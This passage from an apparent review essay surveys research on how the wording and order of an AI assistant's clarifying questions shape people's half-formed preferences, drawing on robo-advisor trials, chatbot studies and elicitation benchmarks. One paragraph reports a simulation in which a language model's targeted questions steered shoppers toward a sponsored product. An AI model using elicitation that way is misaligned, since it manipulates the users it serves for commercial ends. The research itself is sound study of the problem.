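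The order in which people think of reasons depends on the person as well as on the question. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (Hardisty, Johnson and Weber, 2010), 898 Americans chose between products, such as airline tickets, that were identical except that one included a charge for its carbon emissions. Calling the charge a "tax" instead of an "offset" made Republicans and independents less willing to choose the more expensive product, but made no difference to Democrats. The word "tax" led many Republicans to think of objections first, and they could then think of fewer benefits.

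Neutral wording would not easily keep an assistant from favoring one side, since "tax" was neutral for some of these people and loaded for others. The assistant could ask people to think of reasons on both sides, but it would still have to decide which side they thought about first.

### Answers that harden

A half-invented answer may do more harm if people hold on to it, and people sometimes defend even answers they never gave. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Lund, Sweden, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only about 13 percent of cases. In the rest,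 they readily explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the wrong face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

People may not care enough about a choice between strangers' faces to object when it is altered, so political opinions are a harder test. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues recorded the views of 140 people and secretly switched some of their replies to the opposite side. The participants corrected only about half of the altered replies. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had moved toward the false replies, and considerably further if the researchers had asked them to explain the altered reply.

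This can matter even when nobody deceives Ana. If she taps "long-term growth" without much thought and the assistant stores "Ana prefers growth", she may read that months later, accept it and be able to give reasons for it. An assistant that asks for her reasons in order to understand her better could strengthen the belief.

Asking people what they would do can also change what they do. Steven Sherman (1980) phoned residents of an American town and asked whether they would give three hours to a cancer charity if asked. Nearly half predicted that they would. When the charity called a few days later, 31 percent of those who had made a prediction agreed. That was fewer than had said they would, but far more than the 4 percent who agreed among people who had not made a prediction.

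Effects of that size are unusual. Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 published tests of the question-behavior effect and found an average of 0.24 standard deviations. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) looked only at randomized trials on health behavior and estimated 0.09, and they found signs that even this was too high because trials that found no effect had gone unpublished. So for most activities, a question alone has little effect on what people do later. That is less reassuring when an assistant carries out the answer itself. Ana doesn't need to follow through, because her money will be in the fund a minute after she taps.

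### How much was there before the question

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who had worked with Lichtenstein and Slovic, asked in *Value Elicitation* (1991) what researchers assume about people when they pose such questions. He described a range of possible assumptions. At one end, people have fully formed values on every topic, and a good question only has to avoid distorting them. At the other end, people have a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each specific question. In between, people have stable but partial views that leave some aspects of a topic open. Bratman's partial plans fit this middle view well.

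Fischhoff thought that people could be at any point on the range, depending on the topic. They are more likely to have formed values about things that are familiar, have affected them personally, have been discussed by others around them, and have few and fairly certain consequences. He also pointed out that a questioner who treats a half-formed view as finished records a product of the question as if it were the person's own view. The opposite mistake is to put someone whose view is already formed through a discussion they don't need, which might unsettle a sound view.

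Survey researchers had long known that some answers reflect almost no existing opinion. George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third offered an opinion, although no such act existed. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had thought about it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the research on such answers back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's replies to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Jon Krosnick later attributed many such answers to a wish to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. John Zaller offered a less dismissive account, in which people hold many conflicting considerations about a topic and base their answers on the few that are on their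 minds when asked.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to the human ratings that companies use to train language models. For 18.6 percent of prompts in the datasets they examined, dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. They suggest that a genuine preference tends to stay the same over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, predict what the person does, and fit with the person's related attitudes. The first two can be used to test whether a preference is settled. If Ariely and colleagues are right, fit with related attitudes is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can make later answers agree with an arbitrary first one. Predicting behavior is also weak evidence when the question has influenced the behavior, or when an assistant acts for the person.

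An assistant could in principle run the stronger tests by asking Ana the same question next week, worded differently. She would find this tiresome, and it would be useless if she remembered and repeated her first answer.

### The case for preferences that were there all along

Many economists accept these experiments but reject the conclusion that people have no stable preferences. Plott, who had failed to get rid of the reversals in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have consistent preferences but don't fully know them at first. When they face an unfamiliar task, they respond impulsively, and their choices look unstable. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, they find out what they want. Most laboratory experiments would therefore test people at the beginning of this process.

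If the hypothesis is right, wording and other irrelevant details should matter less as people gain experience. John List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people at a sports card show one of two souvenirs of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Since he assigned the souvenirs at random, about half of the people should have wanted to swap. Professional dealers came close to that, but only about a quarter of ordinary visitors swapped. Years of trading seem to have made the dealers less reluctant to give up what they owned.

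Ariely and colleagues looked for the same kind of learning and didn't find it. Besides the nine rounds of pricing, they ran an auction in which groups of six to eight students competed to be paid for hearing the noise. Bids within each group grew more alike, as one might expect in a market, and to the students this would have looked like discovering the right price. But each group settled near its own arbitrary anchor. Students in low-anchor groups earned an average of 8 cents per noise, and those in high-anchor groups earned 59 cents.

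List's dealers may have differed from the students because they could learn from losing money on bad trades and from seeing other people's prices. The students could compare their bids only with those of others who had seen the same anchor. Ana is more like the students than the dealers. She will probably invest an inheritance only once or twice, and she may not know for ten years whether she chose well. A programmer whose assistant asks every day which testing tool to use can discover a preference much more easily.

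Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar who had produced much of the evidence for constructed preferences, made a different objection in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). A shopper asked whether she wants a soft, medium or firm pillow may well make up an answer on the spot. But once she has slept on them, she will like some pillows better than others, however the shop worded the question. Simonson calls such dispositions inherent preferences. People can have them for things they have never tried, even products that don't exist yet. He argued that researchers had overlooked them because typical experiments compare options designed to be almost equally attractive, where small influences can tip the choice.

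If Simonson is right, a constructed answer can be false. Ana might agree that she could live with a large loss and then discover, during her first bad month in the market, that she can't sleep. On Simonson's view, her answer misstated a tolerance for loss that she already had but that asking her in advance could not have revealed, whereas on a purely constructive view she had no existing tolerance to misstate. Both views imply that the assistant should trust her answer less, but only Simonson's gives it a reason to start with a small sum and see how she feels.

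A recent theory traces the instability to how people categorize a problem. Costa, in *Why We Make Different Choices When Faced with the Same Problem*, describes work by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Giacomo Lanzani and Andrei Shleifer, who propose that people first recognize what kind of problem they face and then attend to the features that usually matter in problems of that kind. Shoppers who see jam on a supermarket shelf treat it as something to buy and look at its price. When the same jam is in an elegant jar on a wooden board, they treat it as something to enjoy, so they think about its flavor and will pay more, even though their preferences and information are the same. The economists offer a model and no new experiment, but the model shows that choices can vary with context even if preferences stay fixed. Ana may likewise focus on safety if an assistant calls her money "savings"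 and on returns if it calls the money a "portfolio".

### When wording matters most

These effects vary widely in size, and the literature overstates many of them. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 findings from across psychology and replicated 15. The typical effect was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the retests. The framing, question-order and anchoring effects tested in Klein's earlier project replicated better, but anyone who uses a single striking experiment to predict how much a panel of buttons will influence real users will probably overestimate the effect.

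Wording affects answers least when the person has dealt with the matter before and seen how it turned out. Ana probably knows whether she will need the money for a house next year, and ordinary changes of phrasing won't change her answer. Comparisons within one familiar category also seem fairly stable, since nearly all the business students ranked the two wines the same way whatever their social security number. Choices in which one option is clearly better for the person seem fairly stable too, because a small influence can't change them.

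Wording has more influence when the question is new to the person, when it asks for an amount on a scale they have no feel for, or when the options involve a trade-off between different kinds of benefit. "How much risk are you comfortable with, from 1 to 10?" meets all three conditions. *Measuring labile values*, an early review of research on poorly formed preferences, warned that in such cases the questioner can introduce random error, systematic error or overly extreme judgments.

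If wording mostly tips choices between options that a person likes about equally, she loses little by her own standards. This is true of many things assistants ask about, such as the tone of an email. But she can lose more when the options look equal to her only because she doesn't yet know how they differ. Ana may be unable to choose between shares and bonds today, but her choice could still leave her with very different amounts of money in fifteen years.

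Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same problem in surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect things like wetlands, which few people have ever thought of in dollars. They concluded in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that survey designers should work less like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there, and more like architects, who help build something that will stand up. This gives the questioner a good deal of responsibility for the result and assumes they have the time and skill to build carefully, whereas most assistants ask one short question and offer a few buttons.

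## Experiments in which a machine asks the questions

In most of the experiments described so far, the questions came from a person or a printed sheet, and researchers used the answers only as data. An AI assistant asks through software and then acts on the reply. Researchers have only begun to study this situation, and the best evidence comes from a simpler machine, the automated investment adviser.

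### Investors and the order of the options

Robo-advisors recommend or buy investments based on clients' answers to a short questionnaire. They managed more than $2 trillion in 2025. The response-order effect is a change in answers that comes from listing the same options in a different order. In *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied whether this effect changes what clients do with their money.

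They began with a survey of the American Association of Individual Investors in the week before the 2020 presidential election. Of the 3,146 members who replied, about 90 percent were over 60, and 92 percent had been investing for more than 20 years. Everyone received the same 17 questions, but half saw the options in reverse order. One question, which robo-advisors often use, was how large a fall in a $100,000 portfolio the person could tolerate over a year. A fall of 40 percent was chosen by 39 percent of people when it came first in the list and by 28 percent when it came last. The gap was wider for a question about how long they planned to stay invested. Half chose the longest period when it came first, and 35 percent when it came last.

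By the same reasoning as for the disease problem, at least 11 in 100 of these investors would have answered the question about losses differently if they had received the other version. The real number could be higher, because investors who tend to choose options near the end of a list would partly offset those who tend to choose options near the top.

Seven of the questions asked for facts, such as the person's age or where they lived. Six of these showed no detectable order effect. In the seventh, which asked how long people had been investing, the answers shifted slightly, perhaps because people had to think back several decades. Of the ten questions about preferences, expectations and opinions, nine showed a clear effect. This is what one would expect if order matters most when people don't have an answer ready. However, the order also affected which political party people said they leaned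 toward, and many of them would presumably have said they already knew that.

The size of the effect is easiest to judge from a question about the stock market, where reversing the options raised the average forecast for American share prices by about one percentage point. Knowing someone who had been severely ill with COVID-19 lowered the forecast by about the same amount.

These answers had no real consequences, so Yan and colleagues next ran a randomized trial with a Chinese robo-advisor that has about 150,000 clients. The firm requires each client to answer 11 questions on topics such as income, experience and attitude to losses. It adds up the answers to give a risk score between 18 and 89, which places the client in one of five risk categories. In every question, the trial showed the most cautious option first to clients with even account numbers and the most adventurous option first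 to those with odd numbers. By April 2025, 7,141 clients had taken part.

Listing the adventurous options first raised the average risk score by 3.35 points. The average client scored 67 and the top category starts at 69, so a small increase could move many people into it. The share of clients in the top category rose from 48 percent with the cautious options first to 57 percent with the adventurous options first, and the number in the lowest category fell from 161 to 78. As a check, the researchers looked at 3,142 people who joined after the trial, when the order no longer depended on the account number. For them, having an odd or even account number made no difference.

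The category affects which investments a client can buy. A client in the top category receives a report that begins "Your risk profile is Aggressive", and the firm offers a managed strategy with the same name. The target for shares is 47 percent in that strategy and 24 percent in the firm's most cautious one. Clients one category lower can open the Aggressive strategy after seeing a warning, but to buy its riskiest products they must retake the questionnaire and score higher.

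Of the 1,746 clients who bought one of the managed strategies during the trial, those who had seen the adventurous options first put an average of 3,280 yuan more into the Aggressive strategy, about 12 percent of a typical purchase. The difference was barely statistically significant.

But seeing the adventurous options first made clients 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy a managed strategy. Only about a quarter of clients bought one, so this is roughly one would-be buyer in ten. This also complicates the first result. If cautious people dropped out of only one group of buyers, the buyers left in it would have put more into the Aggressive strategy on average, even if the questionnaire had not changed how any of them invested.

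Yan and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire placed some clients in a category whose strategy they found too risky, so they did not invest in it. They infer this from what people bought, and other explanations are possible. If they are right, these clients recognized the mistake when they saw the recommendation, which fits Simonson's view that people can have a real tolerance for loss that a question measures wrongly. The mistake may still have hurt them, since someone who would have been content with the cautious strategy may have ended up with no investment.

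Clients who picked their own funds showed the same two effects more weakly, which the researchers think is because these clients took a more active part in each decision. For the same reason, they expect, but haven't tested, that the order of options matters more in the United States, where robo-advisors usually invest the money automatically after the questionnaire. An assistant that buys a fund as soon as Ana taps a button would be closer to the American arrangement, because she would have no later chance to back out.

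The trial lasted only a few months, so it cannot show whether the clients came to regret their purchases. It also reports averages and does not identify which clients' answers depended on the order.

### The same kinds of problem from a chatbot

People might be more or less careful when a chatbot questions them in conversation than when they fill in a form. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what one already has. Their 1,100 participants talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The chatbot first asked about an unrelated subject, such as music, then described a decision and asked the participant to choose.

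One decision was between two teaching jobs. College A was prestigious and offered a fair chance of a permanent post, while College B was less prestigious and offered a good chance. The chatbot told some people that both jobs were new offers. It told others that they already worked at one of the colleges and asked whether they would stay or move. Of those told they already worked at College A, 70 percent chose it, compared with 53 percent of those told they worked at College B. In another problem, people divided a road safety budget between two programs. When one division was presented as the current policy, 51 percent chose it, compared with 14 percent when the alternative was the current policy.

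These effects arise partly because people can have good reasons to keep what they have, and not only from the wording. Someone who already works at a college has a reason to stay, because moving across a country is expensive and disruptive. People who have organized their work around a budget also have a reason to keep it, though a weaker one. An assistant that tells Ana she currently holds a savings account, and asks whether she wants to keep it, is reminding her of a fact that may deserve some weight, but it is hard to know whether 37 percentage points is the right amount.

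The third problem was the closest to Ana's. People chose between a moderately risky investment and a very risky one. Pilli and Nallur report that the status quo had no effect on this choice, but their table does not fit that conclusion. In it, 27 percent chose the very risky investment when they held neither, and 78 percent when they already held it. If the table's two labels are swapped for that last group, about three quarters of people chose the moderate investment in every condition, and the reported result is correct. If the labels are right, this was the largest effect in the study.

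The project's other paper, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), combines data from the same 1,100 people with data from 548 others, who faced three problems about framing. One was a version of the disease problem. Another gave the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. In the last, people said whether they would travel by car or public transport, with or without a reminder about the environment.

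Before the problem, some people answered easy yes-or-no questions. Others had to compare four imaginary musicians and remember the details, which was harder because the chatbot described each musician by reference to earlier ones. Of the three framings, only the disease problem and the environmental reminder had a significant effect, and only after the hard conversation. Status quo bias was about equally strong after both conversations.

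Pilli and Nallur conclude that mental effort can make people more sensitive to framing. This would matter for an assistant that asks a long series of questions, because the person would already be tired by the last ones. But they planned for only about 42 people in each group. With so few, the study could have missed a modest framing effect in the easy conversation, and part of the difference between the two conversations could be due to chance.

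The researchers had written the decision problems in advance, so the chatbot was delivering a script. They also did not give the same problems on paper to a comparison group, so the results do not show whether a chatbot influences people more than a form does. The closest evidence on that comparison comes from a study of memory, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), in which researchers interviewed people as witnesses and included misleading questions. The questions misled people in 21.6 percent of responses in a survey, 26.8 percent with a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and 36.4 percent with a chatbot that used a language model to converse freely. A week later, the figure for the language-model chatbot was almost unchanged.

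The researchers relate this to earlier findings that confirming a witness's answer strengthens false memories. Assistants often confirm answers too, with phrases such as "Great choice". It is unknown whether this also strengthens a preference. It may not, because Ana can at least look at the fund again and ask herself whether she likes it, whereas a witness who is wrong about what happened may have no way to check.

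### Changing only the question

In most of these studies, the researchers don't know what people wanted before they answered. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues avoided this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by teaching people what to value. Their participants learned a simple driving game in which they lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of short routes.

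The researchers were interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviors is better. The system has to assume something about how people make these judgments. In the driving game, a person could judge a route by the points it had earned so far or by how good the driver's decisions were. A driver who turns back for a nearby coin may be temporarily ahead on points but have made the worse decision. The researchers compare this to a lottery, where buying a ticket may have been a mistake even if it wins.

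Three groups of nine people answered differently worded questions about the routes. The first group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the second "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift toward judging by points. The question about decision-making moved people toward judging by the quality of the driving, but the shift was too small to be statistically significant.

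A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, with ten people in each group. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider both the points so far and where the vehicle had ended up. The wording had no significant effect of that kind, but it significantly shifted people toward judging by the quality of the decisions, which the researchers had not intended. An assistant that writes a new question for every user will probably also influence answers in unplanned ways, since even people who study these wordings did so.

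Results from groups this small call for caution. Each person compared many routes, but the statistical test treats each comparison as independent, so one or two unusual people could account for much of a result. More forceful methods had clearer effects. When the researchers displayed a score beside each route, or trained people to apply one standard in the same game, the answers moved strongly toward that standard.

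The three questions mean different things, so people who answer them differently are not being inconsistent. This is what makes the experiment useful. The participants all knew the same point values, so the wording could affect their answers by changing which standard they applied, without changing what they valued. "Prefer" left the choice of standard to them. An assistant could likewise ask Ana which of two funds has done better, which she would feel better about owning, or which is the wiser choice. She might name different funds without changing her mind about anything, and the assistant might store any of these answers as her preference.

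Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this kind of influence as a way to improve training data. In the first driving experiment, systems that learned from answers to the reworded questions more often played the game almost perfectly. But the researchers could tell that the answers had improved because the game had a known scoring rule, and there is no such rule for Ana's savings.

### A check that found no influence

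Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, looked for an influence on people's judgments and did not find one. They proposed generative active task elicitation (GATE), a method in which a language model interviews a person for five minutes to learn how that person wants a task done. Before each question, the model, GPT-4, received the conversation so far and an instruction to ask whatever would be most informative.

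The researchers tried three kinds of interview. In the first, the model asked open questions, such as what hobbies the person enjoyed and why. In the second, it asked only yes-or-no questions. In the third, it made up specific cases and asked about them, for example whether the person would want to read an article about fusion cuisine. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict how the person would judge new cases.

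Li and colleagues tested GATE on three topics: which online articles people would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Of the 388 participants, 241 had an interview, 86 wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead, and the rest labeled example articles. In most comparisons, the interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs, and people generally found them no more demanding. The paragraphs were limited because people do not always know their own rules. For example, one participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk and later accepted one that ended in .edu.

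Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed what people thought. Everyone judged the same test cases at the end, so the researchers could compare the people GPT-4 had interviewed with the people who had written paragraphs. For each case, they plotted the share of one group that answered yes against the share of the other. The points fell near the line where the two shares are equal, and the researchers concluded that the interviews had not changed people's views.

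This check would probably have revealed a large change in one direction. If GPT-4 had kept mentioning hungry children and most people had become more willing to excuse the theft of bread, the interviewed group would have answered yes more often on many of the cases, and the points would have moved away from the line.

The comparison would have been much less likely to reveal a small change. For each topic, 26 to 30 people wrote paragraphs and 58 to 92 had interviews. If people are evenly divided on a case, groups of this size will differ by ten or more percentage points about a third of the time by chance alone. An effect as large as the one in the American investor survey could easily be missed on any single case, although it would show up if it shifted answers in the same direction on many cases.

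Changes in opposite directions would also cancel out in the group's average. GPT-4 asked each person different questions, so it might have made one participant stricter about theft and another more lenient. Detecting this would require comparing the same person's judgments before and after the interview, but nobody judged the cases beforehand. The people who wrote paragraphs spent up to five minutes putting their views into words, which may also lead people to construct preferences, just as an interview does.

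Li and colleagues compared people who had an interview with people who did not. They did not vary the wording of the questions or the order of the options between groups, so their result provides little evidence about whether different questions would have drawn out different answers.

So the GATE result doesn't contradict the robo-advisor trial. Even a brief effect on someone's answer can matter a great deal if a machine acts on that answer. An investor might choose a loss of 40 percent because it is at the top of the list, and five minutes later judge investments exactly as she would have otherwise. A check like Li and colleagues' would correctly show no change in her general attitude to risk, but the robo-advisor would still have recorded her answer and put her in a higher category.

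The GATE results are also somewhat in tension with each other. Li and colleagues count it as an advantage that the interviews brought up considerations people hadn't thought of. If those considerations were relevant, they should have changed at least a few judgments. Perhaps they affected only occasional cases, which the check would have missed.

### What people stop checking

Questions can also affect how people treat the assistant's work afterwards. Zheng and colleagues, who ran the smart lock experiment, gave each of 180 participants three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, an apartment or a car. Each decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement, such as the one-week deadline for the lock, with an open preference, such as who would install it.

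For half the participants, the assistant asked about two of the three open preferences and followed their answers. For the other half, it asked nothing, and the researchers filled in the preferences at random. In two of the three decisions, the researchers also planted an error that broke one of the fixed requirements. For instance, the assistant might follow a person's wish to install the lock but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the error by comparing the recommendation with the instructions beside it on the screen.

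| | Assistant asked nothing | Assistant asked two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted a recommendation with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Did not ask to change the paragraph with the error | 57% | 66% | No |
| Named the error when requesting changes | 38% | 30% | No |
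| Said afterwards that they had noticed the error | 50% | 40% | No |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |

People who had answered questions read for less time and accepted more, but the experiment doesn't settle whether they checked less well. Their recommendations matched their preferences better, so they had less to change. Requests that came purely from personal taste fell from 19 to 11 percent, which is what clarifying questions are supposed to achieve. In the other group, some people who rejected a faulty recommendation may have done so because they disliked it, without noticing the error. The three rows about the error itself avoid most of this problem. In all three, the people who had answered questions did worse, but none of the differences is significant.

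The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that people who have answered an assistant's questions are more likely to accept a recommendation when its error is in a part they were asked about. When the error was in such a part, people accepted the whole recommendation 60 percent of the time and named the error 23 percent of the time. When it was elsewhere, they accepted the recommendation 43 percent of the time and named the error 37 percent of the time. Both differences are significant. Fewer people also later said they had noticed the error when it was in a part they had been asked about, 37 against 43 percent, but that difference is not significant.

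The 37 percent figure is almost exactly the rate at which people named errors when the assistant had asked nothing. This suggests that the questions made people less watchful only about the matters they covered. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a point they have discussed is settled, or they may see their own choice reflected in a paragraph and take this as a sign that the whole paragraph is right. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the assistant always followed the answers it received. People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check its work, although they did not rate it as more trustworthy.

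Ana could make the same mistake. Suppose she has told the assistant that she must be able to withdraw her money at any time. It asks whether she wants growth or income, she taps "growth", and it recommends a growth fund that locks her money in for two years. The recommendation matches her latest answer, and she may not check it against her earlier requirement.

The participants did not have to live with their choices, and they might have read more carefully if they had. The experiment also covered only one kind of error, broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual mistake, so the researchers left factual mistakes out of the main experiment. If the assistant had misreported a fund's fees, Ana would probably have missed it whether or not she had answered any questions.

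Zheng and colleagues did not test whether people had formed their preferences on the spot, but their findings bear on what happens when people do. The Chinese clients who stayed out of the market apparently looked at the recommendation and realized that it didn't suit them. If answering a question about something makes people look at it less closely, fewer of them will notice when a recommendation doesn't suit them.

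### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies randomly varied the wording of an AI assistant's clarifying question, let the assistant act on the answer, and then checked whether people still wanted the result. The robo-advisor trial came closest, since it varied the order of the options and recorded real purchases. But it used a fixed questionnaire, and the researchers had no independent measure of what each client wanted beforehand.

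That measure matters because the central prediction is that changing the form of a question should mainly move people without a settled preference. The investor survey supports this only indirectly, because its finding that order affects opinions more than facts is about a difference between kinds of question, not between people. To test the prediction itself, researchers would have to ask people about a decision twice, some weeks apart and in different words, before an assistant asks them in one of several randomly chosen forms. They could then see whether the form mainly affected people whose two earlier answers conflicted.

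Such a test would be harder to run with a modern assistant than with a questionnaire, because the assistant designs the whole question and may do so differently for each user. The effects of its choices might add up, or they might average out over many people while still mattering to each person. Some coding tools already label an option "Recommended", but none of the studies here tested the effect of that label.

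Some researchers have used simulations, which are much cheaper. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a test with 40 shopping tasks in which a language model chose a product after a simulated shopper answered a question. The model chose the sponsored product in 40 percent of tasks after a neutral question and in 70 percent after a targeted one. The researchers acknowledge that they have not validated the simulation against human shoppers. Like the simulated users described earlier, the shoppers also started with fixed preferences, so the test can show only how a question reveals one part of a preference and leaves another hidden.

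## Questions to people who have not yet formed a preference

When Ana has no view on bonds, an assistant can't help her just by leaving her views alone. If it asks her to choose, the order of the buttons may influence her answer. If it guesses, she gets what most people want. It could instead explain what a bond is, show her what each portfolio would have lost in a bad year, and let her react. Good human advisers do this, and few people would call it manipulation. Explaining the options also helps her disagree with the assistant's own suggestion, since she can't object to a fixed-term deposit locking her money away unless she knows that it does.

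Gregory and colleagues made a similar argument about environmental surveys, and they describe an older experiment that shows why asking may not be enough. Respondents compared deaths from various causes, such as smoking or a nuclear accident, with a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for the other. Both groups gave almost the same multiples, so the dollar values they implied differed by a factor of 100. The respondents had clear views on which deaths were worse but apparently no view on what a death was worth in dollars. Gregory and colleagues concluded that a survey on such matters must work as "a kind of tutorial". Since there is no earlier dollar value to check the answer against, they judge a survey by its procedure, such as whether the researchers first found out which aspects of a wetland matter to people.

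### What people need before they can answer

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that most shopping assistants, and most tests of them, assume an expert user who can answer any question about what she wants. Their example is a new hiker buying boots. She can give her size, budget and favorite color. But she may not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that tread depth affects where she can walk safely, so she can't answer a question about either.

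Their model of such users, COPREF (short for co-constructed preferences), draws on Fischhoff and later research on constructed preferences. Each simulated user has a target item x*, such as a particular pair of boots, and there is a set F of features that could matter, such as price, width and tread depth. On each feature, the user would prefer the value that x* has. But at turn t she has a view only on the features in a subset S(t), and can discuss and judge items only by those. S(t) equals F from the start for an expert, but for everyone else it starts small and grows during the conversation.

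What makes it grow depends on the feature. COPREF borrows three categories from the economics of information:

- Search features, such as price, need only a question.
- Experience features need examples, because the user knows what she likes only when she sees it.
- Credence features, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, need an explanation.

If the assistant merely asks about an experience or credence feature, S(t) stays the same.

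To check these categories, Saracay and colleagues gave 25 people an online form about shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and people differed in which features they needed help with. Participants stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after reading an explanation.

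These figures show that help enables people to answer, but not that their answers would last. The researchers counted any text in the box as a preference, and by that standard the people in Cincinnati who gave opinions about a nonexistent act had preferences too. The study may also understate how often people lack a preference, because the researchers treated every immediate answer as settled.

Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a benchmark in which assistants help simulated COPREF users find clothes, films and books. Each target item is something a real customer bought or rated highly, and the user usually starts with a view on only a few features. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation before it searches the catalog and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features it has a view on by then, and the pair succeeds if that item is the target.

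Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3 percent when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but 27.6 percent with COPREF users. None of the five models tested scored above 56 percent in any of the three areas. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of its questions only asked users to confirm what they had already said. No model gave technical explanations unprompted, although the models' instructions summarized the three categories. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent.

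Part of the drop comes from how the benchmark sorts features. It infers the categories from each customer's past purchases rather than from what people can understand, so no simulated clothes shopper can say whether she wants something waterproof until she has seen examples, and every simulated reader needs an explanation before she can have a view on a book's author. Real shoppers could usually answer both questions right away. But GPT-5.2 also had trouble with ordinary elicitation, scoring only 57 percent when users could answer every question, compared with 27.7 percent with COPREF users.

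### Finding out by seeing drafts

Some preferences are hard to put into words, even for a person who knows the subject well. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writer who asks an assistant for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal, which feels wrong to her, so she suggests a unique tone. The assistant asks what kind, and she doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional for her, and a toned-down version is too distant. She realizes only after several more turns that she wants to reveal something personal while keeping her emotions restrained. She can't answer the clarifying question, but the failed drafts give her something to compare.

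DiscoverLLM is a method for training assistants to help in such cases. It uses simulated users whose requirements, which Kim and colleagues call intents, form a tree with broad ones at the top and specific ones below. One branch of the writer's tree runs from "unique tone" to "personal but composed" to "personally revealing but emotionally restrained". She starts out aware only of the top one, can discover a requirement only after the one above it, and can ask only for what she has discovered. After each reply, the simulator updates her state:

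I(t+1) = I(t) ∪ {i in R(t) : the reply engages i}

Here I(t) is the set of requirements she has discovered by turn t, and R(t) is the set of undiscovered requirements directly below them. A reply engages a requirement if it asks specifically about that requirement or contains a draft that satisfies it. A personal draft, or the question "Should it be more personal?", therefore moves her down the tree, but "What kind of tone?" is too general to do so. Each related but wrong option also brings her closer to a randomly chosen threshold, and when she crosses it she begins to sense what she wants.

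Kim and colleagues trained two small open models with a reward that gives the assistant one point for each requirement the user newly discovers and subtracts up to one point if its reply is too long. They scored the models by the share of requirements that users discovered, excluding those discovered with every model or with none. In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 percent, against 39.0 percent for the untrained model with written instructions to help users explore. Llama 3.1 8B improved at creative writing and drawing but not at technical writing. With only the written instructions, Llama's score for drawing fell from 45.6 to 40.0 percent, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer.

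The researchers also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the DiscoverLLM model, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the untrained model and 72 percent for the model with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84 and 80 percent is one person. People who used the trained model were satisfied earlier in the conversation and tended to finish sooner.

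### The hidden target

COPREF and DiscoverLLM drop the assumption that users can say what they want, but they still assume that each user wants something definite. In COPREF this is a target item, and in DiscoverLLM it is a complete tree that a language model builds by working backward from an existing story, article or drawing. In both, a preference never changes once the user has formed it. The assistant can reveal the target quickly, slowly or not at all, but cannot change what the target is. If an assistant led a hiker to boots that suited her better than the target, COSHOP would count that as a failure.

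Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction and construct their intents entirely through interaction, "giving the assistant greater influence over what intents form". Their model covers only discovery, in which the assistant brings up possibilities that the user is already disposed toward.

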